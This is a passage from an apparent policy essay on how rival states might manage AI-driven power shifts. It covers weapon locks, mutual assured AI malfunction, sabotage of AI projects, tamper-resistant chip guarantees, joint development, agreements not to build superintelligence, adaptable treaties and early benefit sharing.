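A lock that checks a weapon's location is much simpler than one that checks whether a war has started. With the second kind, the weapon's owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. Location locks would suit drones that defend a border, but not nuclear missiles, which would deter nobody if they could never enter enemy airspace. Weapons with location locks would also have to make up most of the arsenal, since otherwise the state could attack with its other weapons.

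Automatic degradation would penalise an attack after it began. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centres if sensors detect that their own country has launched a first strike. They compare this with the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Once a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025 and the sanctions returned the following month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A power switch would work without anyone's recognition, but that also means a false alarm could cripple a country that had attacked nobody.

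### What Washington could do with existing technology

Patell and Guest also propose more conventional measures. American developers could add respect for sovereignty to their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want a model to behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could narrow the exceptions that let the Pentagon keep weapons programmes secret from most of its members, and require the president to consult it before using force.

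Such laws would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill, which never passed, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That definition would not cover a disarming strike that autonomous weapons carried out in an afternoon without soldiers taking part, which they could do. A president might also order the strike as a covert operation, and in "extraordinary circumstances" would have to tell only eight members of Congress. New rules for AI weapons might also make rivals suspect that the United States was about to acquire them.

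Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably not reassure a rival who was sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. Reassuring such a rival would take a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about a realistic rival, who would be unsure whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States would get it, and what it would do with it. The rival might also expect to catch up eventually, so the promise would need to last only until then.

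Suppose a weaker state, Boral, rates the harm of losing its sovereignty at 100 and the harm of a preventive war at 10. Boral then has reason to attack a stronger state, Arden, if it thinks the chance of losing its sovereignty is above 10 per cent. It puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 50 per cent, the chance that Arden would then get one at 50 per cent, and the chance that Arden would use it at 60 per cent. Multiplied together, these give a 15 per cent chance of losing its sovereignty, so Boral attacks. Arden could prevent this by persuading Boral that the chance of Arden using its advantage is below 40 per cent, which modest measures might achieve. If Boral were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that Arden would get it, Arden would have to bring that chance below 10 per cent.

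But Boral's uncertainty may not last. If AI progress raised the first two estimates to 90 per cent each, and the chance that Arden would use its advantage were 40 per cent, the overall risk would be 32 per cent. The measures that kept the peace a year earlier would then fall far short, even though Arden had kept every promise.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to rely on threats to sabotage each other's AI projects rather than on promises, a system they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The United States and China could begin with spying and covert interference in a training run, then move to open cyber attacks and physical strikes on data centres or their power supplies. As a last resort, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

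The main warning sign would be what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AIs develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. They want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke each step of escalation, so that a state could back down after a mild one. They also propose keeping data centres away from cities, making AI projects more transparent, and perhaps giving rival states joint control of off-switches.

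Fujimoto and Benz count Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a form of arms control, although in its simplest form it needs no treaty. Under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it would act before its rival had finished building its AI system.

Critics doubt that rivals could detect a dangerous project in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a circular problem. States are supposed to gain access to each other's projects by threatening sabotage, but they can't make a precise threat until they know what is happening inside. It is also hard to define when a rival has gone too far. AI already helps researchers and will probably take over more of their work gradually, so there may be no clear threshold.

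Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give an intelligence recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also think a vague threat can work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyber attack with nuclear weapons, without defining exactly what would count, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison only partly supports their case, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a company could automate its research without outsiders knowing. A rival might therefore not realise there was anything to punish.

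Sabotage may also do too little damage. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI developers save copies of their models during training, so they can go back to an earlier one. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, but this only slowed them down.

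Rehman and colleagues add that a state which stops its project to avoid sabotage loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to Arden, a project costs 10, and sabotage ruins it 80 per cent of the time. Arden can expect to gain 10, and would expect a loss only if sabotage succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. A cautious government might still not try, particularly if it also feared war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it only slowed a determined rival, since the rival would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, which would reveal its intentions.

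The gravest danger of sabotaging AI projects is escalation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that under the nuclear policy the United States adopted in 2018, it might respond to a very damaging cyber attack with nuclear weapons. China might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and then its threat of sabotage would not be credible. The United States could also threaten massive retaliation and make its data centres harder to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that sabotage has mostly happened in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from today's relations between the two countries.

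Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers, and that agreed steps and more transparency would reduce them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly supports this, finding that the risk of escalation rises both in a race and under deterrence. It also predicts that this kind of deterrence will be temporary as chips and algorithms improve. So MAIM may well be safer than an unrestricted race, but that doesn't make it safer than a verified agreement, which Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will eventually lead to.

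MAIM also depends partly on a promise of restraint. A leading state would have to leave its projects open to sabotage, and it could start protecting them once it was far enough ahead. MIRI would prefer that states threaten action much earlier, when a rival makes advanced chips or gathers them into large data centres. These activities are easier to see, but the threat would also cover a great deal of ordinary business.

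### Guarantees built into chips

The tamper-resistant processors that Aarne and Petrie propose could help inspectors, and rival states could also use them to enforce common rules on each other's chips. This might support either of two kinds of guarantee.

A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead. The simplest version limits training runs or the total number of chips in data centres, but the leading state's AI could still find better algorithms within those limits. States could instead limit what models can do, if they had tests that a determined government couldn't fool. They could also share the leading models. A rival could run one privately on secured chips without being able to copy its weights, and the owner couldn't take it back.

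States could also hold a mutual veto, with each bloc able to switch off much of the other's compute by refusing to renew the licences on its chips. Aarne and Petrie compare this to MAIM with less explosive consequences. They don't expect states to use the veto often, since it would mainly give a lagging state something to bargain with.

A sovereignty guarantee would let the leading state keep advancing, provided it didn't threaten its rivals' nuclear deterrents or deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Governments could ban some foreseeable threats by treaty, as they did with missile defences in 1972. To rule out weapons that nobody has thought of yet, they would have to watch a country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie think this might become possible if AIs on secured chips did most of the research, but it would be very intrusive.

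The leader would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, because it could keep its economic advantage. A lagging state may not want to wait, because by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, it would be far behind in almost everything. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it might therefore press for a balance-of-power guarantee while it still had some leverage.

These chips could help when a state's intentions change, because they would accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large majority, had signed them. A new president couldn't quickly repeal the existing rules. A country that made its own chips could still leave by producing unrestricted ones, but that would take time. If Arden and Boral each had 100,000 secured chips and Arden began making 5,000 unrestricted ones a month, it would need 20 months to match Boral's stock, compared with the three months' notice that New START required for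 withdrawal.

That protection would disappear if Arden found a flaw that unlocked its existing chips. Arden could then escape the rules immediately and refuse to sign any repair while Boral remained bound, which would cause the kind of sudden shift in power the system was meant to prevent. Patell and Guest also note that the technology may still need several years of development.

### Building together, or not building

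Rivals could avoid the question of who gets ahead by putting all frontier AI development into one international project. Its members wouldn't need to reveal separate programmes to each other, though they would still have to check that nobody was running a secret one. Aarne and Petrie think this is a lot to ask politically at present but could grow out of shared access or mutual vetoes.

The United States made a similar offer in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have taken over all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have destroyed its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. The United States was asking the weaker side to accept limits immediately in exchange for an American promise to disarm later. An AI project would be easier to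 agree on if it began while neither side had such a lead.

States could also agree not to build superintelligence. This would prevent the most dangerous shift in power, so nobody would have to promise not to exploit it. Katzke and Futerman favour such an agreement, with verification. They argue that a state that wins the race to build superintelligence might still lose control of it, or concentrate so much power in a few hands that its democracy would not survive.

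The AI race has been described as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, racing together is worth 1 and holding back alone is worth 0. Each state should then hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If racing alone were worth 4, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. The trust dilemma therefore depends on leaders believing that winning would be worse than a shared halt. A president who is confident that the AI can be controlled, and expects to be the one controlling it, may not believe that.

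Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a halt would last, because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and would suspect each other of continuing in secret. Katzke and Futerman reply, in effect, that inspectors could verify the absence of a superintelligence project because it would be easy to tell from civilian AI and would not be integrated with the rest of the economy. This seems optimistic as long as the same data centres train frontier models and serve ordinary customers. An agreement limited to the largest training runs would have a better chance, at least until smaller runs became dangerous too.

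### Treaties that expect the balance to change

Some treaties have included terms that allow for change. The Washington Naval Treaty required a new conference after eight years to consider technical developments. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let a party exceed its limits on some ships if a country outside the agreement built enough ships to threaten it. The drafters of these clauses expected change to take years, and negotiators worried about AI would need clauses that respond faster.

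The parties could agree to a very short-term treaty. A government that expects to fall behind might accept terms for one year that it would never accept for ten, and the limits would have less time to become obsolete. However, New START took about a year to negotiate, so the parties would be negotiating almost constantly. A one-year treaty would also let the stronger state leave each year without breaking a promise. It would limit the harm of a bad bargain for both sides but do little to reassure a rival about the future.

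Scheduled renegotiation within a longer treaty looks better, as long as the parties agree in advance what happens if talks fail. If the limits would lapse, the stronger state can escape them by stalling, whereas it has a reason to keep talking if the old limits would continue or become stricter. A state that knew it was ahead would resist such a rule, but two states have more reason to accept it while each thinks it might fall behind.

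Countries can also adjust limits without a new treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its lists of controlled chemicals, and its members used it to add the Novichok nerve agents after an attack with one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. After a delay that long, a limit on training compute could be badly out of date.

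A formula would work faster, such as cutting the limit by two-thirds each year to match threefold gains in training efficiency. But if efficiency only doubled each year, the limit after two years would in effect be less than half what the parties had intended. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, the limit would be about 11 times too loose. The parties could let a technical panel correct the rate every few months within a range set by the treaty, but this would give them a reason to try to influence the panel's estimates.

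Sharing benefits early would help in a different way, by compensating the declining state before it weakens. In the strait example where the declining state's chance of winning a war falls to 0.3, it can get at most 1.4 from peace but can expect 1.5 from war. The rising state can expect 0.6 from peace and 0.3 from war. If the rising state could give its rival something else worth between 0.1 and 0.3 this year, such as money or access to its models, both would do better than by fighting. The rising state should spread the transfer over the year, so that its rival would lose whatever it had not yet received if it attacked.

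The leading state has to pay its rival before power shifts, because a promise to share wealth later is no more believable than a promise of restraint. It could also give its rival chips, which would narrow the gap between them directly and make peace more valuable to the rival. Politicians in the leading state would probably call this tribute, or complain that they were arming an enemy.

### What could start now

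| Remedy | What has to be true | Can it start now? |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and stricter domestic rules | Rivals are unsure that the leader will become dominant | Yes |
| Chips held abroad | The host can destroy them in time, and the leader keeps adding more | Yes, on a small scale |
| Active shields and automatic degradation | Sensors can recognise a first strike, and rivals can inspect the weapons | Mostly research, apart from simple location locks |
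| Deterrence by sabotage | Rivals can see a dangerous project in time and stop it without causing a war | Yes, though nobody has agreed on the warning signs |
| Guarantees built into chips | Both sides trust the design, and few unrestricted chips remain | No, it may need several years of development |
| Joint development programme | The leader will share its lead, and nobody runs a secret rival project | Talks could start, but the project would need better verification |
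| Agreement not to build superintelligence | Each side prefers a shared halt to winning, and can check the other | Talks could start, but verification is only partly ready |
| Review clauses and adjustable limits | Both sides accept a rule for what happens when talks fail | Yes, in any new treaty |
| Early sharing of benefits | The leader has something valuable that it can afford to give | Yes |

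Most of the measures that governments could adopt this year rely on rivals being unsure about the future or on leaders caring about their reputation. A large, fast shift in power would weaken both. The chip-based guarantees could be more reliable, but if they take four years to develop and the shift takes 18 months, work that begins when the shift does will finish two and a half years after it ends. A government that wants these guarantees available would have to fund the research before knowing whether it would need them. The work would preferably include engineers from the rival bloc, since neither side would trust a design that the other had produced alone.
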